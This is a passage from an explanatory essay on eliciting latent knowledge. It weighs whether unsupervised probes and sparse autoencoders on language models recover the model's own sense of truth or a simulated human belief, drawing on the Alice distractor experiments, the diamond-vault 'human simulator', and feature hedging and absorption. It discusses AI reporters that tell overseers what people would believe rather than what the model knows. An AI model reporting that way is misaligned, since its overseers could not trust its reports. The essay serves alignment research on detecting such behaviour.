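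Real data doesn't end in "Banana", so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the researchers added a sentence stating that Alice thought it was positive or negative, choosing between the two at random. With Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. The problem appeared in every layer they examined.

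The last of these experiments left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about, and the prompt showed Alice answering three examples. In the modified version, she got every question about companies wrong, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". Half the test texts were about companies. The 50 probes from contrast-consistent search differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on the company texts but did well on other topics. The other two methods stayed accurate, although the activations formed clusters for Alice's answers as well as for the correct ones.

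The results varied a good deal between models:

| Inserted feature | Chinchilla | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Word usually wins, but less so on topic classification | Similar, with lower accuracy; chance on topics | More resistant, though some probes find the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Opinion wins after one mention | Opinion wins after one mention | Opinion often wins, after five mentions |
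| Alice's unstated opinion | Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes follow Alice on companies | Probes mostly separate companies from other topics | Accurate with or without Alice's bias |

Farquhar and colleagues warn that they do not know whether the feature tracks a belief. In the stated-opinion experiment, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. The unstated-opinion experiment does not allow this shortcut, but its final sentence is about what Alice says, and the prompt includes a statement that she will answer wrongly about companies. A probe that correctly classified that final sentence as true or false would therefore also match Alice's answers.

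The strongest results therefore involve a feature that may only match words, and the result that looks most like belief comes from one method and one model. The mistakes that matter for the pretraining argument are ones that real groups of people make, and none of the experiments used one.

The results clearly show that these methods return whatever is prominent, and wording alone could change what that is. On questions built around common misconceptions, Chinchilla's accuracy rose when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally. Contrast-consistent search uses the logic of true and false and principal component analysis does not, yet the two agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, so the logic seems to have contributed little.

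### The prediction for later methods

Farquhar and colleagues expected better methods to avoid trivial distractions such as the word "Banana". They predicted that the deeper problem would remain, because powerful models can simulate people's beliefs, and those beliefs obey the same logic as the model's own knowledge, so more logical checks would not rule them out.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods with Llama 3.1. They took pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

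Another test used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political stance. When the prompt asked for correctness, nearly every method's answers still matched stance more closely than correctness. This included a probe trained with labels on easier questions, so having some labels did not solve the problem. The prediction has held up fairly well for methods that give one answer per statement.

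### Why an autoencoder need not choose

Unlike a method that can keep only one direction, an autoencoder can keep many features at once. Suppose each activation is the sum of ±3 along one direction, for Alice's opinion, and ±1 along a perpendicular direction, for the review's sentiment. A method limited to one direction minimizes its squared error by keeping Alice's, which leaves an error of 1 rather than 9. A dictionary with four latents, two for Alice's possible opinions and two for the possible sentiments, can represent both.

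Chinchilla's activations were similar. They fell into groups by Alice's opinion, and each group split into subgroups by the review's sentiment. The activations still contained information about the review's sentiment, and a large enough dictionary could have learned a latent for it.

Canavan and colleagues found some evidence that keeping more directions helps. On the political statements, only a set of methods that combined 128 or 256 principal components followed correctness more closely than political leaning. The same approach did not help when they asked about sexual explicitness in news comments, where toxicity was the more prominent feature. They did not test an autoencoder, and a weighted combination of components is not a separate latent for truth.

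The theorems apply only partly to autoencoders. The loss in contrast-consistent search depends only on the probe's answers, whereas an autoencoder must rebuild the activations. A latent for the number of letters would help with this only if the activations varied with that number. But swapping two latents in the dictionary, along with all their weights, does not change the autoencoder's loss, so training cannot mark one of them as "truth".

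Someone must still pick that latent after training, and a consistency check can't identify it, because a latent that responds when an answer matches Alice's opinion gives opposite readings for "positive" and "negative", just as a latent for truth would. For an autoencoder, the DeepMind experiments are therefore evidence of a problem in choosing a latent rather than in learning one. The model plainly represented the review's sentiment in these experiments, so they leave open the more worrying possibility that the model has no separate feature for truth.

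### A short list of truth-like features

A year before these experiments, Burns (2022), in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, guessed that the models of the time might represent only something like "what a human would say is true". Later models that knew more than people might add a feature for what the model itself takes to be true. If they still learned from human text, they would presumably also keep the feature for what a human would say, and his method might find that one. He thought this likely to happen by default.

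He replied that the list of candidates should be short. Models often benefit from representing whether a statement is true and whether people would think it is, but rarely from representing whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could list the candidates by finding one truth-like feature, then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. If the model's own belief is on the list, they need only enough information to identify it.

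Burns measured this information in bits. Each bit halves a list, so three bits are enough to choose among eight candidates, and ten are enough for 1,024. He expected one to three bits to remain, and did not think that ten would be very different. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million latents, so picking one takes about 25 bits. Narrowing that dictionary to 1,024 truth-like latents would supply 15 of those bits.

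Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list is short. They argue that a model predicting internet text could use features for superstitions and for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They are probably right, but the number of candidates matters less than it seems, since picking one out of 10,000 would take only about 13 bits. Every bit has to come from a test that separates the model's belief from somebody else's, which a consistency check can't do.

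An autoencoder does make the listing easier, because its dictionary is a fixed list that researchers can go through. Suppose a model stores 20 unrelated facts along 20 separate directions. Adding these directions together, each with a plus or minus sign, gives a new direction that treats each statement and its negation as opposites. There are about a million ways to choose the signs, and only one gets all 20 facts right. A search over directions could return any of the resulting sums. In this example, though, the dictionary would contain 20 latents for single facts and none for truth in general.

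### Questions beyond human knowledge

To tell the remaining candidates apart, Burns suggested a test that he credits to Beth Barnes. Researchers would collect questions that only a model with more than human knowledge could answer. The feature for human belief should give probabilities near 0.5 on these questions, because humans don't know the answers, while the feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0 or 1. If one candidate gives probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 on 200 such questions, and another gives mostly values below 0.05 or above 0.95, the second represents the model's own belief.

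An autoencoder's readings are harder to interpret because a latent's value is not a probability, and zero could mean "false", "undecided" or "not relevant here". Researchers would need one latent for "true" and another for "false", and would have to treat zero on both as having no opinion. The sparsity penalty also pushes latents toward zero, regardless of what the zero would mean.

A more basic objection is that people can be confident and wrong about questions they can't answer. A recent example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and decades of work had improved on it only slightly. Researchers built a theory on the hypothesis that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. Both 3SUM and a similar problem about shortest paths reduce to a third problem, which many had come to regard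 as "one of the most reliably hard" in the field, according to *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). The paper refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that lowers the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying method.

Suppose someone had run the test a year earlier on the statement "Some algorithm solves 3SUM with an exponent below 2". A latent for expert opinion would probably have pointed firmly to "false". If the model already had the answer, the latent for its own belief would have pointed just as firmly to "true", and the test could not have distinguished the two. If the model could find the answer only by reasoning at length, the latent for its own belief might have been near 50/50 when it read the sentence, and the test would then have picked the expert-opinion latent.

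Burns replied to this objection that researchers choose the questions, so they can choose ones on which people have no opinion. An example might be whether a protein that nobody has studied binds to a certain drug. This is a good answer, though a limited one. The test has to identify the right latent only once, and researchers could then read that latent on disputed questions such as 3SUM. A few badly chosen questions among 200 would do little harm.

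It assumes that the model represents people as undecided on every question where real people are undecided. That is doubtful, because the model learns about people from text, and people who have no view on a question seldom write about it. A simulated person may therefore lean one way on a question that real people would leave open.

Canavan and colleagues found a related problem when they mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method should have given confident scores on the maths and scores near 50/50 on the politics. Every label-free method they tried was about as confident on the politics as on the maths, or more so. They add in a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that one prompting method treated all politically liberal answers as correct. Value judgements differ from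 unanswered factual questions, and some methods had only learned to tell maths from politics. Still, truth-like scores do not settle near 50/50 just because a question has no known answer.

Confidence also doesn't single out the model's own belief, because a latent for what a fictional genius would say could show just as much confidence, and so could a latent unrelated to truth. Burns considered a feature for what a misaligned AI would say. He suggested that if such an AI lies deliberately, its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those of the honest candidate. In a short talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Varma (2024) proposed looking for differences in how the model represents truth and other features. Neither had tested the idea.

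The objection therefore defeats the test on hard questions in general, but not on carefully chosen ones. Even then, the test can only provide evidence against a candidate latent. If one latent gives no clear answer where another does, the first probably doesn't represent the model's best guess, but the second could still represent somebody else's opinion. The chosen latent would also have to represent the model's view both on the obscure questions used to choose it and on questions that people confidently get wrong, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

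A latent's accuracy would be better evidence than its confidence for judging whether it records human beliefs. If its accuracy was well above chance on questions that nobody could answer at the time, it could hardly be a record of what people believed. Checking this means waiting until somebody finds the answers, which then serve as labels.

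## The case that how truth is encoded matters more than labels

Optimists and sceptics disagree about the effect of training without labels. A third view is that labels matter little and the outcome depends mostly on how simply the model encodes truth. This view appears in a comment on Burns's 2022 essay, apparently by Paul Christiano, who led the work on the diamond vault. The commenter agreed with much of the essay but doubted that supervised and unsupervised methods differ as much as Burns thought.

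### Why cheating is complicated

If truth lies along a single direction, a reporter can read it with one weighted sum. Most of the cheating strategies that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021 need far more computation. A human simulator, for example, has to reason as a person would. An ordinary probe trained on labels, with a penalty on complexity, should therefore find truth before a way to cheat. Label-free methods also work mainly when truth is simple to read, so Christiano thought both kinds rest on much the same assumption.

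The 30 wrong labels show how much simplicity can achieve. One way to compare two reporters is to count the bits needed to describe each one, plus the bits needed to list the labels it gets wrong. The simulator gets none wrong. The direct translator gets 30 of the 1,000 wrong, and listing them takes

log₂(number of ways to choose 30 items from 1,000) ≈ 190 bits

The list of exceptions takes about 24 characters of plain text. The translator wins unless a simulator is almost as short, and nobody could fit a model of human reasoning into 24 extra characters. But the translator's advantage shrinks as labels accumulate. With a million labels and the same error rate, the list takes about 24 kilobytes, and with enough labels the simulator would win.

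The comparison also changes if the language model already stores human belief along a direction. The two reporters are then equally short, so the 30 exceptions favour the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues saw something like this when almost half of their probes followed Alice's unstated opinion on companies. Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything simpler than a full imitation of a person, but human beliefs pass many of the same checks as truth. The simplicity argument therefore works only against a reporter that has to compute human beliefs rather than look them up.

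Whether labels matter depends on which of the two is simple:

| Encoding in the model | Probe trained on labels | Label-free training |
|---|---|---|
| Truth simple, human belief complicated | Finds truth, despite some wrong labels | Can find truth |
| Both simple | Finds belief if the labels repeat people's mistakes | A single probe finds the more prominent one; a dictionary may hold both |
| Belief simple, truth complicated | Finds belief | Finds belief |
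| Both complicated | Finds neither | Finds neither |

Wrong labels do serious harm only when the model encodes both truth and human beliefs simply. This is possible, perhaps likely, but it is a narrower case than optimists suggest.

### When truth is hard to read

If truth is complicated, a label-free reward can fail in the same way as labels. One proposal the Alignment Research Center considered for its prizes was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator uses only the footage, so it gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator's answer changes with what is behind the screen. Rewarding variety should therefore favour the translator without needing labels.

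The Center's counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. Its answers vary as much as needed, but they have nothing to do with where the diamond is. When simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this reporter is also simpler than the translator, so a preference for simplicity would favor it.

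Burns replied that he had a broader idea of label-free methods. He wanted to combine enough properties of truth that only truth would have all of them, and he did not think human oversight would help much with this. He also did not think truth had to lie along a direction, because contrast-consistent search can use a small neural network instead of a linear probe. In preliminary experiments this worked about as well, but less reliably. A more flexible probe can read more complicated encodings of truth, but it can also satisfy the loss in more ways without tracking truth. Burns's reply depends on having enough properties to single out truth, and he did not have a complete list.

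### Labels as a check

Christiano thought any method would be more likely to work if it used whatever labels were available, but that a method which needed them to perform well had probably overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of the labelled examples. He therefore saw label-free training mainly as a help with validation, because researchers could find a candidate for truth without labels and then use the labels to test it. He was unsure whether it might be better to train with labels and then test for consistency. Burns doubted that, because finding that a supervised probe was consistent would add little information.

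Keeping labels for testing makes particular sense with a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million latents. If each latent responded to statements at random, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 true-or-false labels, so about 32 latents would match all 20. A perfect score on the labels used to choose a latent therefore would not show that it tracks truth.

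The results of contrast-consistent search show how hard it is to isolate what labels contribute. Christiano estimated that the method covered about half of the gap between asking the model directly and training a probe on labels. The average accuracies give a figure of 40 per cent. If the labelled probe only recovered the model's honest answers, the label-free method missed more than half of the possible improvement. But labels may also teach a probe what the task is, such as whether a lukewarm review counts as positive. Both methods were linear, so neither could show how much of the model's knowledge is encoded nonlinearly. Christiano was not surprised that activations contain something close to the model's own output. Burns agreed, but he had expected to need labels to find it.

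Later experiments mostly support the idea that the two kinds of method succeed and fail together. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and another on a mixture of those labels and the loss from contrast-consistent search. The mixture sometimes did better than other methods, but nothing they tried was reliable on all their tests. They also warn that a method can score well on school maths and then fail unnoticed on the questions people want label-free methods for, where they have no correct answers to check against. Labels used for validation have the same limit if they cover only statements that people get right, because a latent for common belief can then do as well as a latent for truth.

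### Would a superhuman model represent truth simply?

Burns made two claims about a future text predictor that knows more than people do. He first considered a prompt that pairs very hard questions, such as which drugs bind to proteins nobody has studied, with their correct answers. He claimed that if the model knew the answer to the next question, it would probably give it, because a good predictor should predict that a run of correct answers will continue.

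Burns also claimed that a model which can do this will represent whether a text is true, because this is useful information about the writer. If the model would not otherwise predict text from a writer who knew more than people do, a prompt could make such a writer likely enough to be worth simulating. He also thought it was much easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to output the answer.

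Christiano accepted the claim about prompts and, as long as "represent" was read loosely enough, the claim about representation, but he did not think this settled the matter. A model could use everything it knows to work out which answer would minimise its loss. This gives the truth after a run of correct answers, but in a newspaper column it gives whatever the columnist believes. The model uses its knowledge in both cases, yet there may be no simple direction that means "true" in both. The argument therefore depends on whether "report the truth" is simpler to read out than "give the answer that minimises the loss", and Christiano did not find Burns's argument on this point very convincing.

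He was most worried that a model's knowledge might not be connected to sentences at all, especially once human text no longer anchored its beliefs. So he wanted label-free methods tested on programs that play Go, which do not learn from true sentences. Burns said he was already thinking about such tests.

Despite these doubts, Christiano and Burns gave the hypothesis similar odds. Christiano thought it was more likely than not to be true, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave it 75 to 80 per cent and guessed that Christiano might say 60. But most of Burns's probability depended on the hypothesis being easy to make true by prompting the model or changing its training. Without that qualification, Burns may have been less confident than Christiano.

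Burns expected future models to represent truth much as the models of the time represented sentiment, and asked Christiano where the comparison failed. One difference is that the wording of almost every review shows its sentiment, while people's writing contains few traces of a fact that nobody knows.

### Bush, fir and house

Even if a model encodes truth simply, an autoencoder may not find that encoding. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has argued that the variables a model computes with need not appear in a dictionary learned from its activations. In one of his examples, an image network uses two variables, "tree", which measures how much something looks like a tree, and "size". An autoencoder trained on this network's activations may return latents for "bush", "fir" and "house", which are common combinations of the two variables in the data.

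The sparsity penalty is the reason. In the table, the two variables each have a value between 0 and 1, and their directions are at right angles. The last two columns give the sum of the latent values, which the penalty keeps small.

| Object | Tree | Size | Sum with latents for "tree" and "size" | Sum with one latent per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Fir | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.27 |
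| House | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Both dictionaries can rebuild all three activations perfectly. The one with a latent per object has a lower penalty for each activation, because the straight line to a point is shorter than the route along the two axes. If the dictionary has enough latents, training favours one latent per object. With even more latents, it may split "bush" into separate latents for bushes of different sizes.

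Bushnaq also describes a network that uses fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length, to draw animals. An autoencoder might learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". But someone could set the variables by hand to make the network draw a unicorn, and the autoencoder has no latent for that. Its latents describe the animals in the data, not the variables the network uses to draw them.

A language model might use both animals and their attributes as variables. One part could look up facts about elephants, while another uses furriness to predict that someone with allergies will sneeze. A linear probe could read either. But if the anim­als' directions are sums of attribute directions, the sum over animals and the sum over attributes each give the whole activation. A dictionary that used both sets at full strength would produce twice the activation. Halving every value fixes the total,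 but then no latent has the value that the model's own computation uses. The formula x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … is therefore an extra assumption that does not follow from each feature having a direction.

Critics have three replies. First, a language model does a huge number of things, but only a few at a time, so a lot of the sparsity is real. Second, a dictionary of limited size has no room for a thousand latents for every task, and may do better with fifty that are active together. Third, dictionaries trained on networks with random weights look much worse, so latents seem to reflect something that models learn, though this does not prove that models compute with them.

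### A truth variable without a latent

The same thing could happen to truth. A model might have one direction for truth and another for common belief, at right angles, each with the value +1 or −1. A dictionary with four latents could use them for "true", "false", "believed" and "disbelieved". Two latents would then be active on every statement, with values adding up to 2. The dictionary could instead use them for familiar facts, surprising truths, misconceptions and obvious falsehoods. Only one would then be active, with a value of 1.41. Dictionary size and reconstruction quality are the same in both cases, so the sparser set of four combinations has a lower loss.

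No latent in this dictionary means "true". To recover truth, a researcher would have to sum the latents for familiar facts and surprising truths, which requires knowing that they belong together. A larger dictionary could split truth into much narrower latents, such as "surprising truth about medicine". A probe trained on good labels could still recover truth from the raw activations with one weighted sum. In this case, removing the labels makes the result worse, even though the model encodes truth in a very simple way.

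The combinations would be useful too. A latent for misconceptions, for example, would show where the model disagrees with people, provided that it responded to the model's own judgement and not merely to subjects known for their myths. The critics' point about limited space also gives some hope for a single truth latent, because truth applies to every subject and one shared latent would take up less room than hundreds of separate ones. Bushnaq suggests starting from the model's weights, breaking them into simple circuits, and seeing which directions those circuits read and write. This could find a truth variable that the dictionary had split up.

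### What the other two views must answer

The optimists need evidence that models encode truth simply on questions where people are wrong. Even with it, they would have to explain why a labelled probe would not do as well. Their best answer is that when truth and human belief are both encoded simply and the labels repeat human mistakes, the probe could learn human belief instead. They would also have to show that some latent, or a small group that researchers can recognise, encodes truth.

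The sceptics need to show that human belief is as easy to read from a model as truth. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people believe, but the model might work this out afresh for each text and never store it along one direction. Bushnaq's objection also applies to the sceptics' prediction, because human belief can be split among many latents just as truth can. A dictionary might therefore have no single latent for either.

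## Which features the training objective keeps

Optimists expect a sparse autoencoder to learn a feature for what the model represents as true, just as it learns any other feature, while sceptics expect it to learn features for human beliefs first. Both predictions are about the training loss, so simple arithmetic can test them before anyone examines the features of a real autoencoder.

### Swapping truth and belief

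Suppose a language model has one direction for "this is true" and another for "people believe this". Its activation on a statement is

x = t·w₁ + b·w₂ + everything else

where t is 1 if the model takes the statement to be true and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the model expects people to believe it. Now imagine a second model that produces exactly the same activations, but in which w₁ stands for belief and w₂ for truth. The autoencoder's loss depends only on the activations and its own weights, so it has the same loss and the same gradients for both models. If training starts from the same weights, it ends with the same dictionary.

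The objective therefore does not reward a feature for representing human belief or for representing truth. If a dictionary keeps a feature for one and drops the feature for the other, the reason must lie in the activations. It could be how often each feature is active, how strongly it activates, or how its direction is oriented relative to the others.

Frequency and size are easy to handle for a feature that is unrelated to the rest. Suppose it is on in a share p of inputs, always with size s. Without a latent for it, the squared error is s² each time. With one, the error is zero and the penalty is λs. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

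p(s² − λs)

With λ at 0.1, a feature of size 1 that is on in 3 per cent of inputs lowers the loss by 0.027, while a feature of size 2 that is on in only 1 per cent lowers it by 0.038. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training should keep the rarer, larger one. Farquhar and colleagues found that methods that return a single direction also favour prominent features.

Each type of autoencoder can pick out only concepts with certain geometric arrangements. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) showed that a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK works best when concepts differ by angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. On data that broke these assumptions, the autoencoders missed the concepts concerned. An autoencoder would therefore be more likely to pick out a belief encoded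 in a simple form than a truth encoded in a more complicated one.

A common feature with a curved shape can also use up many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on points from a circle. The autoencoders divided the circle into arcs, with each latent active on one of them. Splitting a common feature this finely may lower the loss more than learning a rarer feature would.

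### When truth and belief share a latent

Truth and common belief usually coincide. Suppose their two features have size 1 and lie at right angles, and the offsets are zero. Both features are on in 49 per cent of inputs, each is on alone in 1 per cent, and neither is on in 49 per cent.

With a separate latent for each feature, the autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly. Two latents are active in 49 per cent of inputs and one latent is active in 2 per cent, so the average penalty is (0.49 × 2 + 0.02 × 1)λ = 1.0λ.

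Now replace them with one merged latent that points halfway between the two directions. When both features are on, the activation has length √2, and the merged latent rebuilds it exactly with a value of 1.41. When only one is on, the best value is 0.71, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. The loss is

0.02 × 0.5 + (0.49 × 1.41 + 0.02 × 0.71)λ = 0.01 + 0.707λ

This is below 1.0λ once λ exceeds about 0.034. The calculation ignores shrinkage, in which the penalty pulls every latent value a little below the exact one, but including it raises the threshold only to about 0.035. The threshold would double if both features were twice as large.

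A larger dictionary can add latents for the exceptions, but it needs two, one for "true but not believed" and one for "believed but not true", because a single latent cannot respond only when exactly one of two features is present.

| Dictionary | Latents used | Error | Penalty | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and belief separately | 2 | 0 | 1.000λ | 0.100 |
| Merged latent only | 1 | 0.010 | 0.707λ | 0.081 |
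| Merged latent and one exception | 2 | 0.005 | 0.710λ | 0.076 |
| Merged latent and both exceptions | 3 | 0 | 0.713λ | 0.071 |

Researchers want the separate latents, but these have the highest loss in the table. A dictionary with exactly two latents available has a lower loss when it learns the merged latent and one exception. The loss doesn't determine which exception it learns, so whether researchers get a latent for surprising truths or one for popular mistakes depends on the random starting weights.

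A latent for each exception reduces the loss by about 0.0047. By the earlier formula, a latent for an unrelated feature of size 1 reduces it further if that feature is active in more than about 0.5 per cent of inputs. Disagreements between truth and belief therefore get their own latents only if the dictionary has room left after covering more common features.

The merged latent has the same value, 0.71, for a surprising truth and for a popular mistake, so it is neither a direct translator nor a human simulator. The two values are equal because the two features have the same size. If belief had size 2 and truth had size 1, the merged latent would have a value of 2.24 when both are on, 1.79 for a popular mistake and 0.45 for a surprising truth. Reading values above 1 as "true" would then make it a human simulator. If truth were the larger feature instead, it would be a direct translator.

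This mechanism supports the sceptics' view only if human belief is more prominent than truth across the text used to train the dictionary. The experiments with Alice did not test whether it is.

### Hedging and absorption

Something like this merging happens in trained autoencoders. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the latent learned one of them cleanly. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the latent also picked up a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its component of the first. The researchers attribute this to reconstruction error, because rebuilding two features imperfectly can leave less error than rebuilding one perfectly. In the truth and belief example, a dictionary with one slot would merge the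 two even without a sparsity penalty, since a latent for truth alone would leave an error of 0.5 and the merged latent would leave 0.01.

To look for hedging in language models, the same researchers added 64 latents to trained dictionaries, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. If an old latent had partly represented a missing feature, its direction should lose that component once the feature gets its own latent. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents or fewer, but every dictionary had some.

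In one of their toy cases, the second feature was on 20 per cent of the time when the first was on, and 10 per cent of the time when it was off. An autoencoder with two latents learned both features correctly, so correlation alone doesn't force an autoencoder to merge features when it has enough latents. But the link between truth and belief is much stronger in the worked example, where they agree in 98 per cent of inputs.

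Wider dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call feature absorption. It arises when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can build the direction for "starts with S" into its latent for "short" and leave the general latent off for that word. One latent then does the work of two. If both features are on with probability p₁₁ and the general one is on alone with probability p₁₀, the average penalty is

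λ[p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀]

where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. In their toy example the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.20, so full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30λ to 0.25λ. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so even a tiny penalty favours absorption. The researchers saw it with λ at 0.00003.

In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, researchers found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and its first letter could be identified with a probe trained on labels. The latent for "short" activated instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of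 public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

Truth is an obvious candidate for absorption because it has many special cases. A latent for correct chemical formulas implies truth, so it could absorb the truth direction and leave the general truth latent inactive on chemistry. Similarly, a latent for a well-known myth implies that people believe the myth, so it may leave the general belief latent inactive for that myth. The truth latent is also inactive there because the myth is false, so researchers couldn't use the myth to tell the two latents apart.

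Truth does not strictly imply belief, or the reverse, but absorption can occur without a strict implication. In another toy experiment, a narrow feature appeared with a broader one 95 per cent of the time and alone 5 per cent. The broad feature's latent had a value of 1.00 when only the broad feature was on, but 0.67 when both were on.

TopK autoencoders can also show absorption, because one latent for a combination can match the reconstruction of separate latents while using fewer active units, as *Tree SAE* (2026) notes. Chanin and colleagues saw absorption in a closely related design. It is less certain how widespread absorption is in other conditions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports different results for nested features in synthetic data, and suggests that the difference may come from its denser data, with about eight features active at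 once, or its stricter test for a match.

### How common a concept must be

The result in the worked example depends on spare latents, and real dictionaries give some idea of how many there are. Templeton and colleagues checked their three dictionaries for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Concepts that appeared often in the training text nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. A dictionary had a 50% chance of containing a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that frequency was a little under one appearance in 12 million tokens.

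Large dictionaries have room for a general "people are wrong about this" feature, if the model has one, because it should be active far more often than a feature for a particular disagreement. The shortage of latents affects particular disagreements. If text about the green light on the vault door appears once in a billion tokens, a latent for the guards' mistake about it would probably need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in its dictionary.

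A reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. They also measured frequency by counting single words, which doesn't work for a surprising truth because no single word expresses it.

Synthetic data allows a stricter test, because researchers know which features they put in. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of about 20 of them, and some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real text. Four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent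 of the features, nearly all from the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while a variant called BatchTopK closely matched only 3. Differences in frequency therefore explain much of TopK's failure but not all of the other methods' failures. The features were independent, so the test did not include the strong correlation that makes truth and belief hard to separate.

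In the best-known measure of what a large dictionary leaves out, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, but that measure compares it with setting that layer's activations to zero, which damages the model so badly that even poor reconstructions look good.

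The 10 per cent figure does not show which knowledge was lost. But if training keeps features according to how often they occur, specialised knowledge should be among the first lost, and that is where a model is most likely to contain knowledge that people lack. Adding latents helps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure, because it would have a latent for every possible direction.

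### The autoencoder's own training text

Frequency can mean how often a feature appears in the language model's pretraining text or in the text researchers run through the model to collect activations. Templeton and colleagues used very similar mixtures for both, so they could not tell which one determined the latents. The text used to collect activations is another way for human writing to influence the latents. Even with the language model fixed, the choice of this text affects how often each feature is on, and therefore which latents are worth having.

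Suppose the researchers in the worked example pick statements on which truth and belief often differ, so that both features are on in 30 per cent of inputs, each is on alone in 20 per cent, and neither is on in 30 per cent. The merged latent now has a lower loss than separate latents only if λ exceeds 0.68, twenty times the old threshold. At λ = 0.1, the loss is still 0.100 for separate latents, but it is 0.271 for the merged latent and 0.177 for the merged latent with one exception.

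With three latents, however, the combination of the merged latent and both exceptions still has the lowest loss, 0.082. Training on better text keeps the truth latent in a small dictionary but not in a larger one. Collecting such text also requires someone to know where people are wrong, and the method was supposed to provide that knowledge.

Specialised text seems to produce more specialised latents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that broad training text makes a dictionary of fixed size use its latents for common patterns. Dictionaries trained on medical text had more specific and more interpretable latents for medicine than a general-purpose set for Google's Gemma models. This may help or hurt efforts to avoid imitating human beliefs, because medical text discusses rare facts more often but also repeats whatever doctors currently believe.

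Another approach uses no outside text. For *FaithfulSAE* (2025), researchers gave a model only the token that marks the beginning of a text, let it write, and trained TopK autoencoders on its activations for what it wrote. This means researchers don't choose the text, and it keeps out text unlike anything the model would produce. According to the summary in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), autoencoders trained this way from different random starts agreed more with one another. But the human influence remains, because a pretrained model's output still repeats human beliefs at roughly the rate people express them.

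An autoencoder's training text might even create latents for things the language model doesn't represent. The essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model that has never seen Wikipedia and an autoencoder trained on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder might gain a latent for Wikipedia's citation format because that text is common and produces similar activations, even though the language model has no such feature. Similarly, a latent for "popular myth" could reflect a cluster of similar articles in the autoencoder's training text, even if the language model never uses the idea that people believe something false.

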